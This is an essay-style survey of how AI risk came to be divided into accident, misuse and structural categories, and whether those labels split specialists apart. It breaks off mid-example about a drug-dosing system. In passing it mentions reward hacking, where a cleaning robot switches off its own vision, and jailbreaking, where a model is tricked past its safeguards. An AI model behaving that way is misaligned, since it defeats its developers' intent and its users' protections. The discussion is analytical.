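# Disciplinary Silos in AI Risk: The Accident, Misuse and Structural Categories

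## Accident, misuse and structural risk: what each category covers

Since the late 2010s, researchers and funders have sorted the dangers of artificial intelligence into accident, misuse and structural risks. Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes harm by behaving in ways its developers or users did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. Structural risk comes from incentives and competition among actors, and would remain largely the same if one actor behaved differently. The categories are also central to an argument about disciplinary silos, which are groups of specialists who have their own methods, funding and meetings and exchange little with groups working on connected problems.

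A single event can fit all three definitions. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by almost 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered. In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the staffs of two US regulators concluded that one large investor's automated selling program had set off the fall, as CNNMoney (2010) reported. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the investor wanted to hedge an existing position by selling 75,000 futures contracts, and the program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even while prices were collapsing. Nobody intended that, so it looks like an accident.

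Six years later a London trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing orders he planned to cancel in order to mislead other traders (Fortune, *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud*, 2016). He had used a modified algorithm to place about $200 million of sell orders, more than a fifth of all orders in the period, according to a second Fortune article (2016). His spoofing was misuse, but the crash also had a structural cause, because other firms' algorithms reacted rapidly and made the swings worse in a market already strained by the European debt crisis. Probably none of those firms could have prevented the crash by slowing its own program down. The programs were simple by the standards of modern AI, and people still dispute how much each cause contributed.

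Other cases fit clearly into one category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, gave the example of an accident in which a self-driving car misinterprets its surroundings and crashes. A fraudster who has a language model write thousands of personalised phishing emails is a clear case of misuse. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) discussed that threat when OpenAI was charging a fifth of a cent for 750 words of machine-written text. A clear structural case is a market that drifts toward monopoly because AI gives the largest companies the greatest savings. Every system works as intended, no company intends harm, and if one company held back, a rival would probably take its place.

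### Where the categories came from

The vocabulary was in use by May 2016, when Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why the grantmaker Open Philanthropy would make AI a priority. He listed "misuse risks", "accident risks" and "other risks". The third group covered changes caused by the widespread use of AI rather than by any particular accident or misuse. His main example was automation that worsens inequality and people's job prospects. He expected his organisation to give this group less attention, because he thought such harms would probably develop gradually and do less extreme damage, and that others were probably already doing somewhat more work on them. He discussed competition under accident risks, because institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might take too few precautions.

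A month later, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, gave accidents a technical definition in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They described an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They then asked where in the design process things had gone wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate the answers.

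An accident can happen because the designer wrote down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning might knock over a vase because that route is faster, which is a "negative side effect". If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision, which is "reward hacking". An accident can also happen when the designer knows the right objective but it is impractical to check often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray mobile phones, but it cannot ask the office staff about every object on the floor. Even with the right objective, the learning may go wrong. A robot that experiments with mopping techniques could push a wet mop into an electrical socket, and habits it learned in an office could be dangerous in a factory.

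An engineer could in principle find and fix all of these faults, and Amodei and colleagues deliberately limited themselves to faults of this kind. They said they strongly supported work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but described accidents as another class of problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later matched three of the original paper's problems to real cases and looked for aspects of each that the technical scheme did not adequately address. Karnofsky (2016), in a post also titled *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, welcomed the original paper as work on "accident risk" and noted that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy.

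Brundage, Avin and colleagues published the founding document on misuse, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2018, after a workshop in Oxford with experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The report covers only scenarios in which a person or organisation deploys AI, or compromises someone else's AI system, to undermine another party's security. It sorts the threats into digital (such as automated hacking), physical (such as drone attacks) and political (such as surveillance and targeted propaganda). It explicitly distinguishes its subject, intentional harm, from the unintended harm covered in the earlier AI safety literature.

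Brundage and colleagues excluded indirect threats, such as mass unemployment, from the scope of their report. They also excluded "system-level threats" that arise when actors without malicious aims interact, such as a "race to the bottom" on AI safety between competing groups, or conflicts that spiral out of control because autonomous weapons act so fast. They called such threats real, important and urgent, but left them to further study. So by early 2018 the two best-known documents had each defined a scope and acknowledged that other dangers lay outside it.

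The three categories originated with overlapping groups of people. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both documents. Allan Dafoe co-wrote the report on malicious use with 25 others, and a year later he co-wrote the essay that pointed out what the two categories left out.

Researchers have never fully agreed on what counts as misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described it as the unethical use of AI, with malice as the clearest case. Anderljung and Hazell kept the 2018 report's narrower wording, "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", and explicitly excluded accidents and incompetent use. They conceded that the concept is contentious and political because people disagree about which outcomes are harmful. For example, a government that runs a surveillance programme may well regard it as proper use.

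Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI, divided the subject differently in his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017). He separated misalignment risks, which concern whether AI systems will reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which concern how influential actors will respond to advanced AI. His scheme would have had a place for competition between states or companies from the start. But the terms "accident" and "misuse" caught on, and in February 2019 Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the division between them the prevailing approach in the field. The division has lasted, though "misalignment" (an AI system's pursuit of aims or methods that its developers did not intend) often replaces "accident". Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, told a conference audience that the speakers there disagreed about whether there were three or four types of AI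 risk, but that all of them included misuse and misalignment. He proposed giving up the distinction between those two.

### Why Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure

Remco Zwetsloot was a doctoral student in political science when the essay appeared, and Dafoe directed the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford. They thought the existing work on accidents and misuse was useful but incomplete, and gave two connected reasons.

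The first concerns causes. Someone who asks about misuse looks for the person who misused the technology, and someone who asks about accidents looks for the system that behaved in an unintended way. Both are usually the last step in a longer chain of causes. Analysts who stop at that step consider only policies that act on it, such as ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on plainly dangerous technology, or punishment for the culprit. They miss opportunities to intervene earlier in the chain, which may be better.

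The second reason concerns how the harm could be prevented. In the misuse view, a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access to the technology would have to change. In the accident view, an engineer would have to be more patient, competent or cautious. In both views, the danger would shrink if one agent behaved differently. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations it would not. If one engineer refuses to cut a corner, for example, and the employer finds another who will, the risk stays about the same. Social scientists use "agency" for explanations based on the choices of particular actors and "structure" for explanations based on the situation those actors face. The essay took its term "structural" from that contrast.

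They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than which skier set off the slide. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, explains that many different people could trigger the slide, so preventing it by controlling them means stopping every one. This reasoning is strongest where there are many possible triggers. If only two or three skiers were on the slope, it could make sense to talk to them, and it might likewise make sense to talk to the companies if only two or three could build a certain kind of AI system.

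The historical example was the outbreak of the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways helped to cause the war and to widen it. Armies moved by rail on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or hardly at all, and a state that feared attack could not easily wait to see what its neighbours would do. Many scholars attribute the war largely to defensive decisions and uncertainty. The trains ran as their builders intended and nobody misused them, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes their role. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians still debate how important the railways were. The example shows that a harm of this kind is possible, but not how much of the danger from AI is of this kind.

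They then divided the structural perspective into two questions. One is whether AI changes structures in ways that press decision-makers, including competent and well-meaning ones, to make costly or risky choices. Their leading example was nuclear deterrence. If AI helped one state find another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might feel driven to strike early in a crisis, and the resulting war need not involve any AI system. They also mentioned cyber operations, monopolies, the displacement of workers and the loss of privacy.

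The other question is how existing structures affect decisions about AI, rather than the reverse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited two examples. One was a fatal 2018 crash of an Uber test car, in which engineers under commercial pressure had switched off an emergency brake. The other was the dilemma of military planners who know that autonomous weapons can fail but fear falling behind an adversary who has them. Answers to the first question tend to be dangers that the older categories missed entirely, while answers to the second are often accidents or misuse with their causes traced further back. A reader who treats "structural" as one kind of danger has to group the two together.

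### A perspective or a third category

Much of the later dispute is about whether structure is a perspective or a third category of risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered it as a perspective to complement the other two categories. It was a way of examining how incentives and competition contribute to any risk, including accidents and misuse. But their subtitle lists "Accidents, Misuse and Structure" side by side, and near the end they write of "structural risks" as though these were a separate class. Many readers took the essay to have added a third category.

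The *Clarifications* post describes structural risk as primarily a perspective, with no fixed list of dangers. On this account, the Uber crash was partly an accident but also had structural causes. When companies and researchers spread powerful language models because publication brings them prestige, the resulting danger has structural causes, and if propagandists then use those models to flood the internet with falsehoods, that is also misuse. Only some dangers fall outside both accident and misuse. One example in the post is a future in which competent people with no ill will hand over more and more control to AI systems because anyone who refuses falls behind economically and militarily.

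The post also warns against asking what proportion of the existential risk from AI is structural. If structure is a perspective, the question has no answer, because every risk can be examined from that perspective. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a company causes a disaster by releasing a flawed system in a hurry, and that the disaster requires both the flaw and the hurry. Better engineering that removes the flaw would reduce the risk to zero. So would a change in the market that removes the hurry, if the company's engineers then had time to find the flaw. The technical and structural causes each account for all of the risk, so their shares add up to 200 percent.

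One can still ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular danger, compared with other measures. In the invented case, it would remove the danger completely, and that remains true even though better engineering would do the same.

Asking what share of AI risk is structural makes sense only if structural risk is a category and each danger belongs to exactly one category, so that the shares add up to 100 percent. This requires a sorting rule, and the obvious one is to sort by main cause: a danger caused mostly by incompetence is an accident, one caused mostly by malice is misuse, and one caused mostly by incentives is structural. In the comments below the *Clarifications* post, one of its writers considered this rule and found it unclear what "mostly" would mean. Two analysts could agree on every fact about the Uber crash and still put it in different categories, and their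 estimates of the structural share would differ for that reason alone.

The ambiguity also affects claims about neglect. "Structural risk is neglected" may mean that few people study the dangers in the third category, such as an AI-driven slide toward monopoly. It may also mean that people who study accidents and misuse seldom ask about the incentives behind them. Either claim could be true without the other, and counting the researchers who describe their subject as structural risk would mainly help assess the first.

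Critics of the three-way division say that each category went to a different group of specialists, and that these groups had little contact with one another. They say this left nobody responsible for dangers with important causes in more than one category.

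## Which experts each category brought in, and whether it separated them

The argument about silos is easier to test as a set of separate claims:

1. Specialists from a different profession took up each category.
2. Each profession works mainly on the causes that its category names.
3. Some serious dangers have important causes in two or three of the categories.
4. Nobody owns those dangers.

The conclusion is that such dangers get less work than they merit because of the categories. Even if all four premises are true, the categories may not be the cause. Cybersecurity experts and machine learning researchers might have worked apart however the risks were named.

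The argument combines claims from several authors, none of whom makes the whole argument. Zwetsloot and Dafoe contributed the most. They observed that people concerned with misuse and people concerned with accidents looked to different experts, and argued that both groups tended to look no further back than the last step before the harm. They used the Uber crash to show that an apparent accident can have commercial causes. They blamed the division into misuse and accidents for hiding such causes, but they did not claim that it kept the experts apart or that nobody was responsible for the dangers between the two categories.

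Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) made a similar case about safety and security in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. In older engineering usage, safety is protection against unintended harm and security is protection against deliberate attackers. They argued that researchers in the two fields concentrate on different causes, although an attack can cause the kind of harm that safety specialists try to prevent.

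In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) partly blamed "silos between communities" for AI researchers adopting techniques from safety and security engineers without learning when they apply. For example, failure modes and effects analysis examines how each component of a machine can break. It suits hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that engineers can measure. Software fails because of its design, so the method is a poor way to find what is wrong with a machine learning model. These silos separate AI researchers from the older engineering professions, rather than accident specialists from misuse specialists.

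Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) come closest to claiming that no field takes responsibility for the dangers between categories. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they warned that important issues can "fall through the cracks" when AI ethics and AI safety share conferences but talk past each other.

### What it means to own a risk

A body owns a risk if it has the remit, expertise, money and authority to reduce that risk, and if others can hold it accountable for doing so. A remit alone is not enough. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authority over medical devices, including insulin pumps that a hacker could reprogram, and it already required manufacturers to manage safety risks. But those rules did not ensure that anyone checked whether a device could be hacked. Qi and colleagues recount that the FDA had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure that manufacturers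 considered cybersecurity, and that Congress passed a law in 2022 requiring them to do so.

In other cases, the problem is a lack of money, expertise or authority. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that within a country the biggest obstacle to changing the incentives around AI is usually that regulators lack resources and competence. Between countries, no overarching authority can impose safety rules on everyone, and better contact between professions would not create one. Even if engineers and political scientists studied the failures of autonomous weapons together for years, no body could hold rival armies to a common standard unless the states agreed to create one.

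A foundation that funds research on a risk does not own the risk, because it is not accountable if the harm occurs. Grants and publications show who studies which causes, but little about who is accountable for the resulting dangers.

### Who worked on accidents and who worked on misuse

The claim that each category attracted a different profession rests largely on what Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in 2019. They wrote that people who focused on misuse stressed lessons from other "dual-use" fields, such as biotechnology, where the same knowledge can help or harm. That comparison had started a discussion about whether AI researchers should submit sensitive work for review before publishing it. People who focused on accidents looked to machine learning scientists and engineers. These specialists worked to make systems interpretable, so that humans can see roughly why a system behaves as it does,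 and robust, so that an error or an unfamiliar situation does not cause a catastrophic failure. Many initiatives also included ethicists.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe knew the field well, but they gave no count of who worked on what. They also made a weaker claim than the premise. Computer scientists can learn from biotechnology about the dangers of publication without biologists taking over the subject.

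Zwetsloot and Dafoe hoped that social scientists and historians would join the discussion of structural risk, because many of them spend their careers studying how wars, segregation and climate change can come about without anyone necessarily wanting them. They complained that social scientists had been slow to pay attention to AI, with some notable exceptions, especially in economics. If they were right, structural risk had few specialists of its own in 2019, so the categories could have separated at most two groups by then, those working on accidents and those working on misuse.

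The founding documents suggest that even those two groups overlapped. The 2018 report on malicious use came out of a workshop of specialists from different fields and shared two authors with the main technical paper on accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thanked Miles Brundage, the report's lead author, for help with their essay on structural risk.

They also thanked OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Dafoe worked, for their support. Researchers from both institutions had helped write the misuse report, and OpenAI researchers had also helped write the accident paper. By 2019, OpenAI had therefore contributed to work on all three categories. Open Philanthropy's staff had likewise discussed accidents, misuse and other risks.

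These people founded a small field, and founders are often generalists. Their collaborations show that the categories were not divided among rival professions at the start. Specialists who arrived later, when the field was larger, may have had much less contact with one another.

### Safety and security in research funding

Qi and colleagues gave more concrete evidence about which causes specialists work on. They compared two US government research programmes and concluded that funders had separated safety from security.

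The original call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), bears out what they reported about the safety programme. NSF, which funds much of the country's academic research, offered $20 million over two years in partnership with the foundations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It wanted researchers to design AI systems that stay safe in extreme or unfamiliar conditions, and it gave robustness and reliability under human error as examples of safety. Among the proposals it ruled out were those on security, stating that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". NSF later announced $10.9 million in funding under the programme.

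The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, funded research on adversaries. Its programme on Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception aimed to develop defences against deliberate attempts to fool machine learning systems. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign with visual alterations that led a self-driving car's software to read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit. A human driver would still have recognised the sign. Under this division of funding, a car that misread a stop sign was a problem for NSF's safety programme if the cause was snow and for DARPA if it was a vandal's stickers.

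That looks like two groups of specialists, each paid to study one kind of cause, but NSF also invited research on attackers. A later call for proposals, NSF's *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, included attacks on machine learning among its topics. NSF expected to spend $69 million a year on cybersecurity and privacy under that call, but the money also had to cover cryptography, hardware, networks and much else, so attacks on AI probably received only a small part of it. If NSF's security programme already paid for such work in early 2023, the exclusion may just have prevented two budgets from covering the same research.

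A sensible division of labour can still keep experts apart. None of the four programme officers NSF named in its safety call appears in the longer list in its later security call. A team that wanted to protect a car against both snow and vandals might have had to leave the protection against vandals out of its safety proposal.

Researchers and funders did work across the categories, however. DARPA called deception of AI systems an "acute safety challenge". In *Security Foundations of Safe Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kong described a project to protect systems such as autonomous vehicles from attack when they are built with "safe" learning methods. These methods respect safety constraints but remain vulnerable to attackers during training or operation. In February 2025 the NSF safety programme's grantees met for a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *NSF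 Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, the announcement from Penn Engineering's ASSET Center, the organisers wanted to broaden the programme with themes from the wider study of AI safety.

A bigger problem for the argument is that safety and security do not correspond to accident and misuse. Security specialists protect AI systems from attackers. But misuse also includes harm that people do with a system that works perfectly, as in the phishing example, and work on that kind of misuse is often called safety. Qi and colleagues themselves classed a model's ability to refuse requests for disinformation as a safety problem, although the person asking may well intend harm. They classed "jailbreaking", in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, as a security problem. Each community therefore works on part of misuse, and NSF's exclusion of attackers is not evidence that accident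 specialists ignored misuse.

The same overlap affects how to interpret a word count by Qi and colleagues. In Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 language model, they found "safety" 299 times and "security" only five times, never about the security of AI. Meta's researchers evidently did not think of their work as security, but they may still have considered malicious users, since training a model to refuse harmful requests counts as safety work.

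### A count of AI ethics and AI safety papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured the contact between two groups of AI researchers on a much larger scale, using 3,555 papers from up to July 2025. Of these, 1,775 came from the two main AI ethics conferences, where researchers mostly study bias, fairness and harms to people. The other 1,780 were AI safety papers, which deal more with the technical behaviour and capabilities of AI systems. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an existing collection.

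A language model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. The engagement score measured how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tensions between the fields. The integration score measured how far it brings the two fields' concepts, methods or concerns together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed a paper as "disengaged" if it scored below 3 on both, and 95.4 percent of the papers did. Of the other 163 papers, 72 combined material from both fields without engaging much with the other field's arguments, 59 combined material and engaged with the arguments, and 32 engaged with the other field but mainly to reject its views. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never referred to the other field.

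The scoring was not very precise. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and compared their scores with the model's using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever the scores differed and changed their own scores when the reasons persuaded them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. Agreement would probably be lower than these final figures for readers who had not seen the model's reasons. Still, the large majority of papers are disengaged, so moderate errors would not change the general picture.

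The 95.4 percent figure is harder to interpret. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scores show only that a paper does not discuss them. A paper on how a robot can recognise unfamiliar objects has little reason to discuss discrimination in lending. To know whether the figure is unusually high, one would need the same measurement for two fields known to cooperate well.

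The study also measured a different division from the one between accidents, misuse and structural risk. Its AI safety papers cover adversarial attacks and misuse as well as systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, so accident and misuse research fall on the same side of the division. This is some evidence against the idea that they belong to separate fields, although different people may have written the papers on each.

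One finding suggests that technical specialisation separates researchers more than the type of risk does. None of the 59 papers that engaged with the other field and combined ideas from it dealt with robustness and resistance to attacks, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers. Papers that drew on both fields tended to discuss values and governance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left open how far each field's mix of disciplines shapes the problems its researchers study and the evidence they accept.

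### Whether the categories caused the separation

Engineers and officials separated safety from security long before anyone sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Qi and colleagues cite aviation, nuclear energy, chemistry and power grids as examples. In aviation, safety specialists enforce standards for aircraft and operating procedures, while security specialists screen passengers and reinforce cockpit doors. The two groups need different expertise and resources, and they deal with different organisations.

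In nuclear power, governments treated safety and security separately in negotiations and treaties, partly because a country can share a technique that prevents accidents at little risk to itself, but may reveal its facilities' weaknesses if it explains how it guards them. American officials found the distinction clear enough, but Chinese and Russian each have a single word that covers both ideas, so negotiators had to spell out which one they meant. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that the safety and security communities would still benefit from working together more closely.

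AI funders and standards bodies drew on these older fields. According to Federal News Network, NSF intended its safety programme to apply the principles engineers had learned from building bridges and airplanes to software. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of the Pennsylvania workshop, traces the programme to concern about autonomous systems in control and robotics. In its guidance on AI risk, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology advised people working on safety to learn from transportation and healthcare, and recommended its own cybersecurity framework for security. Anyone who followed that advice would have consulted different experts on safety and security, even if they had never heard of "accident risk" or "misuse risk".

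The AI categories may have reinforced the older boundary. Open Philanthropy helped fund the NSF programme, and its staff had distinguished accidents from misuse since 2016, so the programme's exclusion of adversaries fits their thinking. But NSF did not mention accidents or misuse in its description of the programme, or explain the exclusion. NSF also had a separate security programme, which gave it an obvious reason of its own to exclude adversaries from this one.

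The examples that Qi and colleagues report suggest that, if anything, contact between the specialists grew as the terms spread. If the categories had driven them apart, it should have declined. The 2016 paper on accidents mostly set security aside as a related field. By 2021, other researchers were placing many security problems within AI safety, and the organisers of a workshop on both subjects were calling for the two communities to collaborate. These few examples do not measure contact over time.

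A critic could reply that "safety" and "security" also sort harms by intention, so the nuclear and aviation industries made the same mistake earlier. The reply has some force, because once an industry has separate regulators, training and budgets for accidents and attacks, the terms and the institutions probably reinforce each other. But it attributes the separation between experts to an older habit of sorting dangers by intention, and dropping the three AI categories would leave that habit and the institutions built on it intact.

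The reply also leaves out how a clear distinction can help. The FDA's 2014 guidance helped because it named cybersecurity as something manufacturers had to consider in addition to safety. Qi and colleagues worry that when people fail to distinguish the two concerns, a vague term can hide one of them. Researchers might call for "AI safety" rules and assume these include defence against attackers, while policymakers used to the narrower meaning write rules that leave attackers out.

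The boundary between engineering and the social sciences is a likelier explanation for why so few social scientists studied AI in 2019 than the boundary between safety and security, since neither safety nor security engineers had ever been responsible for studying markets or arms races. Both boundaries are much older than the AI categories. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed the structural perspective partly to bring in social scientists and historians, so the new category may have helped narrow a gap that already existed.

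## Negligence and recklessness between accident and misuse

Accident and misuse differ in whether someone intended the harm. But people also cause harm they did not want, either recklessly, when they knew it might happen, or negligently, when they would have known if they had checked. AI researchers disagree about which category such conduct belongs to.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), the machine learning researcher David Krueger argued that negligence and recklessness fit neither category. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) He published the post on a forum where many AI safety researchers write, and several of them replied in the comments.

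### Krueger's argument

Krueger expected companies to deploy AI systems recklessly or negligently, without properly accounting for the harm to outsiders. He considered this normal for any technology that can do such harm, unless governments regulate it. He argued that calling the resulting disaster an accident suggests that nobody could have predicted it. This excuses the people who researched, built or deployed the system, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. In his view, neither good intentions nor a failure to predict exactly how the system would go wrong excuses them.

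Calling the disaster misuse instead suggests that a supervillain or an extremist set out to destroy the world. Krueger thought that almost nobody wants this. He wrote that most people are just somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. The people he had in mind knew about the danger and went ahead anyway. He expected incentives to push many developers toward the same choice, so he considered most existential risk from AI structural, like climate change.

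Many readers replied that "accident" means only a result that nobody intended. Krueger then added two notes to the post. He accepted that people can use the word this way but thought they usually mean more by it. He objected mainly to the dichotomy, the assumption that every case is one or the other, and much less to either word. Almost every written use he could recall supported that assumption, except in texts that also mentioned structural risk, but he cited no examples. A writer who listed recklessness as a further possibility would probably avoid most of his criticism.

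### What engineers mean by an accident

In the highest-rated reply, John Wentworth wrote that "accident" made him think of a painfully obvious risk that nobody had dealt with, because industrial accidents are usually like that. Rohin Shah gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice within five months. People call the crashes accidents, and they blame Boeing. Shah thought that when a product fails, "accident" leads people to ask why the maker did not fix the problem, while "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation did wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives to be less careful.

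Engineering definitions support Wentworth and Shah. System safety is the branch of engineering that studies how whole systems, including the people who run them, cause harm. Ladkin (1998) quoted a definition by Nancy Leveson, a leading figure in the field, in which an accident is "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)" and causes at least a specified level of loss. Fraunhofer's *Accident* lists European definitions for nuclear power and railways, which depend on whether an event was unplanned or unintended, not on whether anyone could have foreseen it.

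Engineers also use "accident" for failures that had plenty of warning. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) calls the loss of the space shuttle Columbia an accident, although engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch. At any time, NASA had more than 3,000 waivers that let the shuttle fly with unresolved problems, and the shuttle had just over 4,000 components in the most critical classes. Before the disaster, employees received a screensaver that counted down to an important launch for the space station. The paper uses the countdown as an example of how managers can call safety their main goal while pressing staff to meet deadlines.

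Outside engineering, Krueger has more support. The Oxford English Dictionary, as quoted in the Open University's *Assessing risk in engineering, work and life*, defines an accident as something that happens "unexpectedly and unintentionally", or by chance. Another commenter, Olivier Coutu, pointed out that road safety specialists are abandoning the word. Their reason, given in *Loss of years of healthy life due to road incidents of motorcyclists*, a study of the Colombian city of Medellín, is that if a driver breaks the traffic rules and kills someone, the death had a preventable cause and was not an accident. *Injuries are not accidents* makes the same case for injuries in general.

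Each side was therefore right about how some professions use the word "accident". An aviation engineer expects an accident to be investigated, while a public health researcher may take the word as an excuse. Such misunderstandings can make it harder for specialists to work together, but agreed definitions would remove most of them.

The engineers' definition also makes it hard to treat accident and misuse as opposites. In her slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, Leveson counts intentional losses, such as those from security breaches, as accidents. By that definition, a hacker who derails a train has caused an accident. Engineering usage shows that people can be to blame for accidents, but it does not support dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse.

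### Why some researchers keep the distinction

Steven Byrnes defended the distinction between accident and misuse with two imaginary disasters. In both, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system about as capable as people across most tasks, kills everyone. The people who turned it on did not want this in the first disaster, but did in the second. Byrnes worried about the first, but found that newcomers thought he meant the second, even after he had corrected them 25 times. They thought a murderous human was a real possibility, but that an AI system killing against its makers' wishes was science fiction. He therefore needed some pair of terms to tell the two disasters apart.

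*Proposal*, a forum post from May 2023, recommended the term "accident risk" for the same reason. It predicted that the term would remind people of heavy machinery. Society does not let someone run dangerous machinery merely because an expert has a brilliant safety plan or the owner means well, so the comparison might encourage stricter rules for AI. Krueger had feared that the word "accident" would excuse developers.

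Rob Bensinger thought the terms might be poor but found it natural to distinguish terrible outcomes that the developers intended from those they did not. He considered someone who tries to become a dictator with the help of AI but cannot control the system. Bensinger classed the resulting disaster as an accident, because the would-be dictator's aims make no difference if he cannot achieve them. An engineer has good reason to agree, since the system would have the same fault if its owner had good intentions.

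Bensinger also opposed a suggestion to use "recklessness" instead. He argued that few researchers feel reckless at work, so most would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. They might also argue about developers' psychology when they should be studying the AI system. His own complaint about "accident" was that it sounds too minor, since people also use it for breaking a plate.

### The dispute over where to intervene

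Byrnes wondered whether the two sides disagreed about anything except a word. He asked Krueger to imagine a browser extension that replaced "accident" everywhere with a phrase meaning an incident not specifically intended and desired by the people who pressed "run" on the AGI's code. Krueger said he would still object. One reason was again the connotation of "accident", since he thought people who use the word often go on to reason as if nobody could have foreseen the harm. His other reason, which would apply whatever word people used, was that the phrase assumes a single program that somebody runs, and so leaves out many of the ways AI could do harm.

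Byrnes and Krueger also disagreed about what to do. Byrnes wanted researchers to write what he called a manual, a technical account of how to build AGI without losing control of it. He granted that people would also have to cooperate to ensure everyone followed it. Krueger answered that people could instead agree not to build dangerous systems, and he thought "never build AGI" would be an easier rule to agree on than "wait until it is safe". Byrnes doubted that anyone could delay AGI forever, so he expected people to need the manual eventually. David Johnston, another commenter, observed that a technical solution to misalignment seems to address accident risk but not structural risk. He thought it was more important for reducing structural risk to find out which actions are dangerous and stop people from taking them.

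Byrnes eventually agreed that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for existential risk. He imagined a war in which each side's AI systems do what the generals want, including killing bystanders, and together wipe out humanity. The systems behave as intended, but he would not necessarily call either side's conduct misuse. He still considered the line between intended and unintended behaviour "pretty solid" and useful in most cases.

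Categories can also be useful because they lead to different remedies. A commenter called zeshen compared AI to guns. Better safety procedures can stop an actor from mistaking a real gun for a prop, laws and security can prevent school shootings, and diplomacy can prevent wars. Krueger replied that AI is very unlike guns.

*Risk Areas*, a web summary of a technical report on AGI safety, also groups risks by what determines the choice of remedy. It lists misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. An AI system that knows its developer did not intend its actions is misaligned, while one that does harm without realising it has made a mistake. The scheme takes account of what the AI system knows, but not of what the developer knew. A developer who knowingly releases a dangerous system does not fit the structural category either, because the summary reserves it for harms in which "no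 single agent is at fault". This gap matters a great deal to anyone drafting a law, though it hardly affects the design of technical safeguards.

### The legal ladder

Lawyers have long needed finer divisions. A reader who commented on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* listed five, from most to least blameworthy:

1. intent
2. oblique intent, where the harm is a known side effect
3. recklessness, where the person knows there is a chance of harm
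4. negligence, where the person should have known
5. accident, where nobody could have expected the person to know

Only the first, in the reader's view, roughly matches misuse.

The *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal law for US states, has a similar scale, on which a person can act purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, these terms were meant to replace older ones with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously" and "wickedly".

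Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI system that recommends drug doses. After an update, the system recommends far too much blood thinner for patients with weak kidneys, and thirty of them die. In the cases that follow, the flaw and the number of deaths stay the same, but what the managers knew differs.

At first, nobody in the industry has seen this kind of flaw, and the usual tests do not reveal it, so the deaths are an accident even in Krueger's narrow sense. The managers have committed no crime under the Code's general rule, although legislators can pass other laws that impose "absolute liability", which applies regardless of what the person knew.

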